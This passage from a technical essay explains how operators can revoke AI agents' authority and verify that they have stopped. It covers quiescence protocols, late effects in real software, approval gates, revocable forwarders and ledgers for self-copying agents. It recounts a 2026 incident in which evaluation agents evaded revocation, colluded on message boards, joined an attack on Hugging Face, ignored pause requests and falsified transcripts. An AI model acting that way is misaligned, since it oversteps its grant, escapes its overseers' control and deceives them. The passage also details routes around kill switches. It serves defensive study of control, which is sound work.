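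Stopping the processes can also fail on a larger scale. Zhan and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations used their shared credentials for a package repository to build a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but newly started agents could still do the same thing. Within two days they had built another board, and about 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

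### A queued message and a reservation

Zhu and Wang describe a case in which an operator cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the process end, yet an effect still follows. Their case is abstract, so suppose here that the effect is the rental of a server:

1. The coding agent, working under the operator's grant, reserves a server with a hosting company. It then puts a message in a queue, asking a worker program to confirm the order.
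2. The operator cancels the agent's task and receives an acknowledgement.
3. She revokes the agent's token.
4. She sees that the agent's process has ended.
5. The worker takes the message from the queue and confirms the order, and the hosting company charges her company's card.

What the operator saw was accurate, but it didn't cover the message in the queue. The order would fail if the worker had to contact the hosting company through the revoked forwarder. But the worker has its own credential, because it also does jobs for the release agent under a different grant. Shutting down the worker would stop the order but also interrupt those jobs.

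The operator needs quiescence, the state in which no further protected effect can occur under the grant she has withdrawn. Protected effects are those she has chosen to control, such as payments and merges. Programs, including the worker, may still be running in this state.

### Retiring a root

In the example, the coding agent's original grant is root A and the release agent's is root B. The protocol that Zhu and Wang propose for reaching quiescence has five steps:

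1. **Retire the root.** A central ledger keeps a version number for each root. It permanently retires root A's current version, e, and moves on to e + 1. In the same transaction, it fixes the list of services and message channels that the shutdown must cover, and the list of messages that programs have already sent under version e. Repeating the command changes nothing, as with a one-way revoker.
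2. **Stop new grants.** Whoever issues authority now refuses to create, pass on or enlarge anything that depends on version e. Programs that already have such authority can still use it, so the worker could still confirm the order at this point.
3. **Install barriers.** Each service that can produce a protected effect learns of the retirement and puts up a barrier. From then on it refuses every request that relies on version e. It also writes a receipt for each relevant request it accepted before the barrier.
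4. **Account for messages.** The protocol traces every message that programs sent between services under version e, until it knows how each one ended.
5. **Issue a certificate.** Each service signs a report on its own state. A verifier combines the reports and issues a certificate if they are complete and consistent.

The barrier stops the server order if the hosting company installs it before the worker's confirmation arrives, because the company then refuses the confirmation. If the confirmation comes first, the order stands and the operator gets a receipt for it. The company uses its own log to determine which came first, so nobody has to compare clocks on different machines. The barrier works on the same principle as the gate that closes the race inside a forwarder, but it acts where the effect happens.

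Messages need separate treatment because every service can correctly report that it is idle while a message is still travelling between two of them. For example, the queue might report being empty just after sending a message, and the worker might report being idle just before receiving it.

The protocol therefore gives each message a unique identifier. It requires one record when a program sends the message and one when the message reaches its end, which means that a known piece of work accepted it, a barrier refused it, or it expired. Let T be the identifiers that the ledger listed when it retired the root, S those in the sending records, and F those in the final records. The verifier requires

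S = T = F.

Comparing the totals wouldn't be enough, since one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out. If a program accepted a message, the verifier also needs to know what happened to the resulting work.

The certificate guarantees that none of the listed services will accept another protected effect under version e. It doesn't mean that all the agents have stopped, that anyone has undone earlier effects, or that the task is finished.

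### When evidence is missing

The verifier can reach three results:

- **Quiescent:** the evidence is complete, and no route to a new protected effect under the retired root remains.
- **Not quiescent:** the evidence shows a specific problem, such as a message still waiting in the queue.
- **Indeterminate:** the verifier knows of no such problem, but some of the evidence is missing or contradictory.

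A known problem makes the result "not quiescent" even if other evidence is missing, and the operator knows what she has to close. If the result is "indeterminate", she has to get the missing evidence or isolate the service that can't provide it.

The verifier never counts missing evidence as success, because evidence can be missing whether or not the system is safe. Suppose the hosting company neither lists its pending work nor offers a barrier. There may be nothing pending, or a timer may be set to confirm the order tomorrow. The verifier receives the same evidence in both cases, so if it returned "quiescent", it would be wrong whenever the timer existed. Waiting an hour wouldn't help, because the timer might be set for longer. For the same reason, the verifier never accepts a timeout, a series of failed queries or the agent's own assurance as proof.

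But a single service that never answers can block the certificate forever, even if it has nothing pending. The operator would then have to limit the damage some other way, such as by asking the bank to block the company's card.

### Work that has another root

The protocol lets the worker's jobs for the release agent continue, because they never relied on root A. A harder case is a job that started under root A but that root B would also permit, such as testing code that both agents need.

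For each piece of work, the protocol records every smallest set of roots that would be enough to authorize it, and which of these sets it currently relies on. If either root would do, the sets are

{A} and {B}.

When the operator retires root A, the worker may continue the test only after a fresh authorization check under root B. The switch to root B happens in a single step and produces a receipt. The job has to stay exactly the same, with no wider effects than before. If the test needs permission from both roots, the worker has to stop. The server order has to stop too, because only root A permitted it.

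Without the fresh check, the coding agent could protect its orders from revocation by sending them to a worker that also held another grant, which Zhu and Wang call laundering authority. VERA's rule about independent paths determines which agents keep their access, while this check applies to work that the agents have already sent.

### How Zhu and Wang tested the protocol

Zhu and Wang built a small version of the protocol and ran 17 cases. In the most important cases, a worker process scheduled an effect, acknowledged a cancellation from the test program, and then attempted the effect anyway.

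| Action taken | Runs | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancel and retire the root | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancel, retire the root and install a barrier | 2 | Refused in both |

Since the worker had scheduled the effect before any of these actions, the barrier must have caused the refusals. The barrier also held in two further runs, one where the ledger restarted and one where a process was still using an old copy of the ledger.

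The other ten cases included a missing barrier, a message in transit and a job that moved to another root. All 17 cases had the expected outcome, and a separate checking program confirmed each one. The researchers then altered the records in 44 ways and recalculated the checksums to hide the changes. The checker rejected all 44 altered versions.

Zhu and Wang chose the cases and the expected outcomes and wrote both programs, so the perfect scores mainly show that the software follows the protocol. No real service provider took part. The effects were entries in a local file, and a case named after a real protocol never contacted a real server.

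The claim that the protocol works across many services therefore rests on mathematical proofs with demanding assumptions. The proofs assume that the list of services and channels is complete, that every piece of work carries a correct record of the roots it relies on, and that every service has a working barrier and reports honestly. They also assume that nobody can forge a signature and that the ledger never loses or reverses an entry. To show that a certificate eventually arrives, they further assume that failed services recover and that every message reaches an end.

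An operator might meet these conditions for services her own company runs. She can't install a barrier in a hosting company's systems, so for outside services she depends on what the providers choose to build.

### Late effects in real software

Widely used software has the same gap. Santos-Grueiro (2026) demonstrated it in *When Does Authorization End?* by pausing work after its permission check, changing the permission or clearing the queue, and then letting the work continue.

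One test used Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across groups of machines. Santos-Grueiro paused a request to create a settings object, then deleted the permission that allowed it. Kubernetes rejected a new request, which suggested that the revocation had worked. But when he released the paused request, Kubernetes created the object in all 30 trials.

In trials with NATS, a messaging system, deleting the waiting messages from a queue did not stop a program that had already received one. NATS reported zero messages stored or pending, but the program still finished its work and published a new record in all 30 trials. An operator who relied on those counters would have believed that no work was left.

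The third system was Kafka, which stores streams of records on several servers. In all 10 trials, an old request still added a record after Kafka had confirmed the deletion of a permission. Waiting until every server had applied the deletion wasn't enough, because a request that had already passed its permission check could still write.

Each system needed a different repair. For Kubernetes, Santos-Grueiro added a second permission check just before the object was created. For NATS, he waited for the running program to finish before reporting success. For Kafka, he built a fence that tracks every request from its check to its write. The fence blocks new requests that rely on the old permission and confirms the revocation only when no old requests remain, much like a forwarder that counts its running calls. With the repairs, none of the late effects occurred and all the legitimate test work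 finished. The full Kafka repair reduced throughput by 15% to 19%.

The results show that an operator can't assume nothing more will happen just because the revocation command succeeded or the queue is empty. The delays were deliberate, so the results don't measure how often late effects occur in practice.

### Effects that nobody can undo

Santos-Grueiro uses the term "effect frontier" for the last point at which anyone can prevent an effect. For an email, this is the moment the mail server sends it. Delay and staged approval give the operator a chance to act before that point, but afterwards the operator can only compensate for the effect.

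With a delay, the service accepts the agent's request but waits before carrying it out. Airlock can hold a queued message or scheduled effect in this way. The order to hold it must arrive in time, which Zhan and colleagues express as

t + β + L < d,

where t is the time of the decision, β a small planning margin, L the time the order may need to reach the service, and d the earliest moment the effect can happen. They planned for an L of 0.4 seconds, but at the busiest site the slowest 1% of orders took about 2.3 seconds or longer. A one-second delay would therefore be too short. With a delay of ten minutes, the operator would have almost the whole time to notice the problem. A delay suits payments and emails to customers, but it would make every small edit to the code painfully slow, and it achieves nothing if nobody is watching.

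Staged approval removes the time limit. The agent prepares the effect, and the service carries it out only after a person agrees. Khan found a flaw in the approval features of all five frameworks that require approval before a tool runs. If an agent requests a merge that needs approval and sends an email in the same step, the framework pauses the merge, but the email still goes out. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 effects that shared a step with the approval request went ahead during the pause. This matters if the operator expects the pause to stop the whole run.

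Language models sometimes produce such plans. In Khan's tests with live models on unmodified frameworks, an effect occurred before the person had decided in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, and the problem didn't arise. His remedy is a gate outside the framework that holds every effect until the person decides. It added about a millisecond per change and blocked all the violations he had measured, as long as every effect went through it.

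An approval also has to apply to one exact effect. Suppose the operator reviews the fixer's code and approves the merge, and the fixer then adds another change. In a controlled run with GitHub's official MCP server, Santos-Grueiro showed that the server would merge the unreviewed version, because its merge tool had no way to specify which version the operator had reviewed. GitHub's own API accepts a version identifier, and when he supplied it, GitHub refused all 25 merges in which the code had changed and completed all 25 in which it hadn't.

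This problem has occurred in released products. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories for flaws that the makers of three agent products had since fixed. In 12 of them, an approval didn't cover what the agent actually did. In the other five, the approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed. Santos-Grueiro also tested whether five models would notice that they had lost their authority. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorized effects with three of the models, and fewer with the other two. Without a notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have discovered the change by checking. The service should therefore check the approval in the same step that produces the effect.

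Zhu and Wang point out that compensation, such as cancelling the server rental and asking for a refund, needs its own authorization. If only the coding agent had access to the hosting account, the operator could not cancel the rental after revoking that access. She should therefore keep a separate reference that allows cancellations and refunds.

She also has to compensate at the right time. If she cancels the reservation while the worker's message is still in the queue, the worker might place a new order afterwards. In *AID-Guard*, Tong, Dai and Guo (2026) propose a similar precaution for retries: their system replaces a request whose outcome is uncertain only after it has proof that the request had no effect and can no longer have one. They tested only a prototype on a local machine, but the same order makes sense for compensation. The operator should first have the hosting company block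 the old grant, then find out whether the order went through, and only then ask for the money back.

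## What must hold for revocation to stop an AI agent?

On 5 July 2026, OpenAI revoked the credentials of agents that had taken control of one of its internal services. The revocation disabled the old credentials, but agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations found another way to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they had unauthorized access again on 8 July, and the attack on Hugging Face described earlier followed within days.

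An off switch can stop an agent only if:

- every route to a harmful effect passes through a point that can refuse it;
- the agent has no other source of authority;
- someone able to use the revoker can reach it, and the agent can't interfere with it;
- someone notices the misuse in time;
- stopping costs little enough that people will do it.

### Routes around the switch

A forwarder can block only the calls that reach it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company hadn't enabled internet access for many of its agents, but they got it through an internal service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose. A list of the agents' permissions would have missed this route, but the crude estimate that follows every arrow in the permission graph would have included it because the service had an internet connection.

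An operator can use that estimate to decide where to put her switches. She starts with an effect she wants to control, such as a change to the live website, and traces the routes back to her agents. If the build server and the hosting account both act through one publishing program, a switch on that program covers both. She can test the switch by using it at a quiet time and then trying to change the site by each route.

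Such a drill finds routes she forgot to close, but not flaws that nobody knows about. OpenAI's agents exploited several flaws of that kind. OpenAI now wants independent barriers, so that an agent that breaks through one still can't reach the internet.

### Access that no forwarder carried

Once online, the agents found publicly visible credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and used some of them to get into the company's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another. It also describes agents that recognized the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and joined it anyway.

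Suppose OpenAI had put a perfect forwarder in front of each of its internal services and switched them all off on 11 July. The users' credentials would still have been valid at Hugging Face, and any agent that still had a route to the internet could have used them. Revoking a forwarder empties its `link`, but these credentials had never been in one. Only Hugging Face or its users could cancel them.

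An operator can limit what her agents can do with credentials they find by sending all their network traffic through a single gate. When she closes the gate, the agents behind it can't use a stolen password. But a program that an agent has already started on another company's machines could keep using that password.

The operator can also create unwanted sources of authority by restricting delegation too tightly. Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, warn that blocking delegation leads to shared credentials. If the coding agent can't give the reviewer a narrower forwarder, it may share a password instead, and the operator has no kill switch for access through that password.

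Better-behaved agents would look for other access less often. In OpenAI's own evaluation, built after the incident, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. An operator still needs the switch for the remaining cases.

### Who should hold the revoker?

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered its part in the attack almost by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials its agents had used and learned that they were already void. OpenAI could not revoke that access itself, and Hugging Face, which could, didn't know whose agents they were.

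This is a good reason for a service to keep its own revoker. The service can then refuse an agent no matter where the agent got its access, without waiting for the operator to wake up. But a service can monitor only the calls it receives. The repository can detect that the fixer has deleted 50 branches, but not whether the operator asked for that.

The operator knows what she asked for, but she may be asleep or offline. Giving the revoker to more people makes it likelier that someone will use it in time, and also that someone will use it by mistake. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of being unable to act when needed and a 1% chance of stopping an agent wrongly. If these chances are independent, the results are:

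| Who can stop the agent | Nobody stops it when they should | They stop it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 1% |
| Any one of three people | 0.1% | 3% |
| Any two of three, acting together | 2.8% | 0.03% |

The figures are invented, and real failures are rarely independent. One network fault can cut off all three people, and all three can believe the same misleading alarm. Still, the figures suggest different rules for stopping and restarting. If a false stop loses an hour's work, any one of the three should be able to stop the agent, but restoring access can wait until a second person agrees.

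An automatic monitor is faster than any of them, and it can hold `off_switch` without access to the repository. But it will make mistakes just as quickly, so a person should hold a second revoker and decide when to restore access.

Some users lose the ability to revoke, such as a man who has a stroke while an agent manages his bank account. Bucci and colleagues want systems to track a user's "subject agency state", meaning whether the person behind an agent can still direct it. Under their proposal, a short absence changes nothing. If the person is impaired, the agent keeps to actions he authorized in advance for that situation and doesn't accept new instructions as authoritative. If he stops responding, control passes to someone he named beforehand.

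It is hard to tell which state he is in. Bucci and colleagues suggest inferring it from his presence, responses and habits, but they leave open who should make the final decision. A wrong guess could lock a healthy person out of his own agent or let a relative take it over. Naming a second holder of the revoker in advance is simpler and safer, as long as that person can stop the agent but not direct it.

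The agents must have no power over the revoker, no matter who holds it. If the forwarder's source code is in the company's repository, a coding agent like the fixer can merge a change to it, and the build server may install the new version. The operator should keep that code where her agents can't change it and run it on a machine they can't administer. Agents did gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters during the July incident.

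Written orders are a poor substitute for a revoker. During the attack, one agent doubted that it had permission and hesitated, then took another agent's "GO" on their message board as authorization. In another post, an agent complained that others had ignored requests to pause. Only a forwarder's own revoker controls it, so a message that merely claims authority has no effect.

### Noticing in time

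OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the attack. In late May, an internal team observed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The alert that led OpenAI to investigate its agents' part in the attack came on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended.

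Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing warning signs and failing to act on them. These failures need different remedies. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't realize the agents' communication was significant, so better reporting might have helped. In June, the responders had an alert about hacking and could have stopped the running evaluation, but they let it continue. Such an alert is easy to discount when the evaluation is designed to test hacking.

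Whether the forwarder takes 45 milliseconds or one second hardly matters compared with a delay of 22 days. An operator who wants a faster kill switch will usually gain more from better monitoring than from a faster forwarder.

OpenAI already had programs that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Because this estimate was made with hindsight, it is weaker evidence than a test on a new kind of attack.

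A monitor also needs records that the agents can't alter. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. An operator should therefore trust the forwarder's log of calls over an agent's account of what it did.

Accurate records of an unauthorized action may still look normal. Bucci and colleagues describe a proposal that an AI agent and a person wrote together and submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. The relevant working group hadn't authorized the submission, but the records showed a valid contributor using an open procedure. A monitor that checks only for refused calls would not have flagged it.

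### Missed stops and false ones

Someone who sees an alert has to weigh the cost of stopping against the harm the agent might do. Let p be the chance that the alert is genuine, H the harm that stopping would prevent and C the cost of stopping. On average, stopping is worth it if

p × H > C, or p > C / H.

Suppose the harm would be $50,000. If pausing the agents costs $500 in lost work, the operator should pause them whenever the alert has more than a 1% chance of being genuine. If the only switch also locks out every developer for a day, at a cost of $20,000, she should wait until the chance exceeds 40%, and the harm may already be done by then.

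Separate forwarders therefore make revocation precise, and they limit the disruption enough that she can revoke on weak evidence. Withdrawing only the right to write disrupts even less, because the agents can go on reading while she investigates. Revocation that often interrupts good work is harder to justify on weak evidence, as with PORTICO's grants that closed before the agent had finished.

A late stop can be expensive. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training, on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. The company reports significant costs and delays to its research.

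Under OpenAI's new procedure, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the evaluation kept running when nobody was sure. Even under the new rule, an agent making two calls per second can make 3,600 calls in 30 minutes. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown automatic for severe problems. An operator can get much of the benefit now by having the monitor pause the agents at once and using the 30 minutes to decide whether to resume. A false alarm would then interrupt work for at most half an hour.

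This reasoning fails for an agent whose absence is dangerous. Suppose an agent watches the company's network for intruders. An attacker who can trigger its off switch will do so just before breaking in. Bucci and colleagues accept that emergency and safety-critical systems may sometimes need to keep running when a check fails, but they want designers to justify each exception. The network agent's operator could require two people to agree to a stop, and have a simpler program ready to take over.

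An attacker who triggers false stops can also make the operator miss necessary ones. If a false alarm goes off every night, the operator may start to ignore the alarm, or raise the threshold until it no longer catches anything. The operator should investigate repeated false alarms as possible attacks.

### An agent that can still compute

After the operator uses `off_switch`, the coding agent's software can still send prompts to the language model and receive text. The agent can make plans, run up a bill and send messages to people or to agents that still have access.

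She can also put the model behind a revocable forwarder. If the software holds only a forwarder made with `make_revocable(model)`, she can use its revoker to stop the software from getting new text from the model, even while the software keeps running. This won't work if the agent can reach a different model or has a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model that had mainly driven it.

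An operating system can make memory revocable too. In EROS, programs get storage from space banks, an idea taken from its predecessor KeyKOS. Shapiro (2005) explains in *Wrapper design patterns* that one program, the prime space bank, runs all the banks in the system. A program that uses a bank holds a wrapper, a forwarder that EROS provides as a special type of capability. The wrapper contains a reference to the prime space bank and a pointer to the record of the bank the program uses, but the program can't read either one.

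When a program requests storage, the wrapper forwards the request and adds the pointer, so the prime bank can identify which bank the request is for. The prime bank also receives a reference that lets it identify the wrapper and destroy that bank while the others keep working. An operator could give her five agents storage from a single bank and then destroy that bank. This would stop the agents only if the system also reclaimed the memory the bank had already handed out, because they could otherwise keep running in it.

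A system can lease processor time to agents. Suppose it grants them a tenth of a second at a time and charges it to an account that the operator can close. Once she closes the account, the agents can run for at most another tenth of a second. On a system like this, stopping a process is a way of withdrawing authority, because a program can't run without authority over memory and processor time. But the operator controls processor time only on her own machines, and an agent that has rented a server elsewhere can still get it there.

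Shapiro found that EROS rarely needed to revoke one program's access to an object while leaving others' intact. Besides space banks, he could think of only one use of wrappers for controlling access, a monitor that let messages pass up to a higher security level without allowing replies. Each separately revocable object needs at least one wrapper, so the rarity of this need is a reasonable argument against wrapping everything. The argument applies less to AI agents, whose behaviour is much harder to predict than that of the system programs Shapiro had in mind.

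### Agents that replace or copy themselves

An agent that can edit its own code may replace itself with a new version, fork into several copies or roll back to an earlier version. A forwarder handles some of these cases automatically. If the coding agent forks, both copies hold the same `agent_repo`, so they share its switch and any limit on the number of calls. If someone restores yesterday's version of the agent, it returns with yesterday's reference, but the forwarder stays off if the operator has switched it off.

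Problems arise if the launching software gives every version a new forwarder, or if the backup also restores the forwarder's state. Two successors that each receive the original budget can together spend twice that amount, just as the two sub-agents each bought an item.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, from October 2026, proposes a protocol that keeps the accounts outside the agents. A ledger records every version, its parent and what it may do, and a gate checks the ledger at every call that has a protected effect. Let B be the original budget, s the amount that all versions have spent so far, and b₁ to bₙ the amounts that the n active versions may still spend. The ledger enforces

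s + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B.

Suppose the coding agent may spend $100 on test servers and has spent $30 when it forks. Its two copies can share at most $70, say $40 and $30. The first copy spends $25, and then the operator rolls it back to last week's code. The restored version is new to the ledger and can receive at most the $15 that the first copy had left, regardless of the budget it had last week. The $55 already spent, the restored version's $15 and the second copy's $30 still add up to $100.

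A fork also divides the permitted operations. In the prototype, two active copies can't hold the same permission. The ledger retires the old version and activates its successors in a single step. If these were separate steps, a crash between them could leave old and new versions acting at once.

For revocation, each version carries an identifying mark and the marks of all its ancestors. When the operator revokes a version, the ledger adds its mark to a permanent list called Cut. If A is the set of marks that a version carries, the gate refuses its new calls unless

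A ∩ Cut = ∅,

which means that none of its marks is on the list. Nobody has to find the descendants. A copy that has been offline for a month gets a refusal on its next call. Ordinary replacement retires the old version without putting its mark on the list, so the successor can continue.

To restart a revoked line of agents, the operator must wait until no version in the population is still active, then issue a new grant that doesn't depend on the old one. A new version also needs approval from a separate checker that its proposer doesn't control.

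The prototype gave the expected result in all 64 checks, which tested 32 decisions through each of two interfaces. It also passed 16 crash simulations and 32 tests of competing requests, and it was connected to one modified agent or tool from each of two public self-modifying systems. These results show that the prototype follows its rules in the cases chosen for testing. It doesn't verify who is calling it, so a real system would have to prevent an agent from posing as the checker. The guarantee covers only effects that pass through the gate.

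A ledger cannot record what a model has learned. OpenAI reports that the agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a model whose training overlapped with the earlier unauthorized access. The company thinks training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident. An operator who replaces a misbehaving agent with one based on the same model should therefore give the new agent less access than the old one had.

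### What standards bodies want from revocation

Bucci and colleagues want every service to check an agent's current authority at the moment the service acts, and to refuse if it can't establish that authority. They accept that a call and a revocation may always race each other. They consider the speed at which a revocation spreads less important than whether the service needs up-to-date proof before it acts. For a kill switch, speed also matters, because a service that checks at every call will still let the agent through if the revocation hasn't reached its records.

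They also want access to end when its purpose ends, as it does with PORTICO's temporary grants. Renewing a token overnight shouldn't renew the task. Revoking access at the end of every task would also give operators regular practice with the kill switch. But no widely adopted standard specifies how to notify a service that a task is over, and the draft leaves this to future work.

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In a concept paper, NIST asks how to revoke agents' keys and names a standard called SCIM as a possible way to create, update and revoke agents' identities across many systems. That would help an operator whose agents have accounts at 20 services. But SCIM only manages the identities, so each service still has to stop accepting the agent's calls. NIST also asks whether access rules can change automatically when an agent's circumstances do, which an automatic off switch would require.

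*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In a later post based on those comments, NIST argues that many of the problems have troubled identity systems for decades. The project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarises the comments and invites more. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which an executive order of September 2026 requires US agencies to write in place of "AI".

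Bucci and colleagues note that NIST hasn't yet addressed whether the person behind an agent can still revoke its authority, or when a task should end even though the credentials remain valid. The planned project also leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources. It would therefore be more useful to a company in OpenAI's position, which has to control its own agents, than to one in Hugging Face's, which has to refuse other people's agents.
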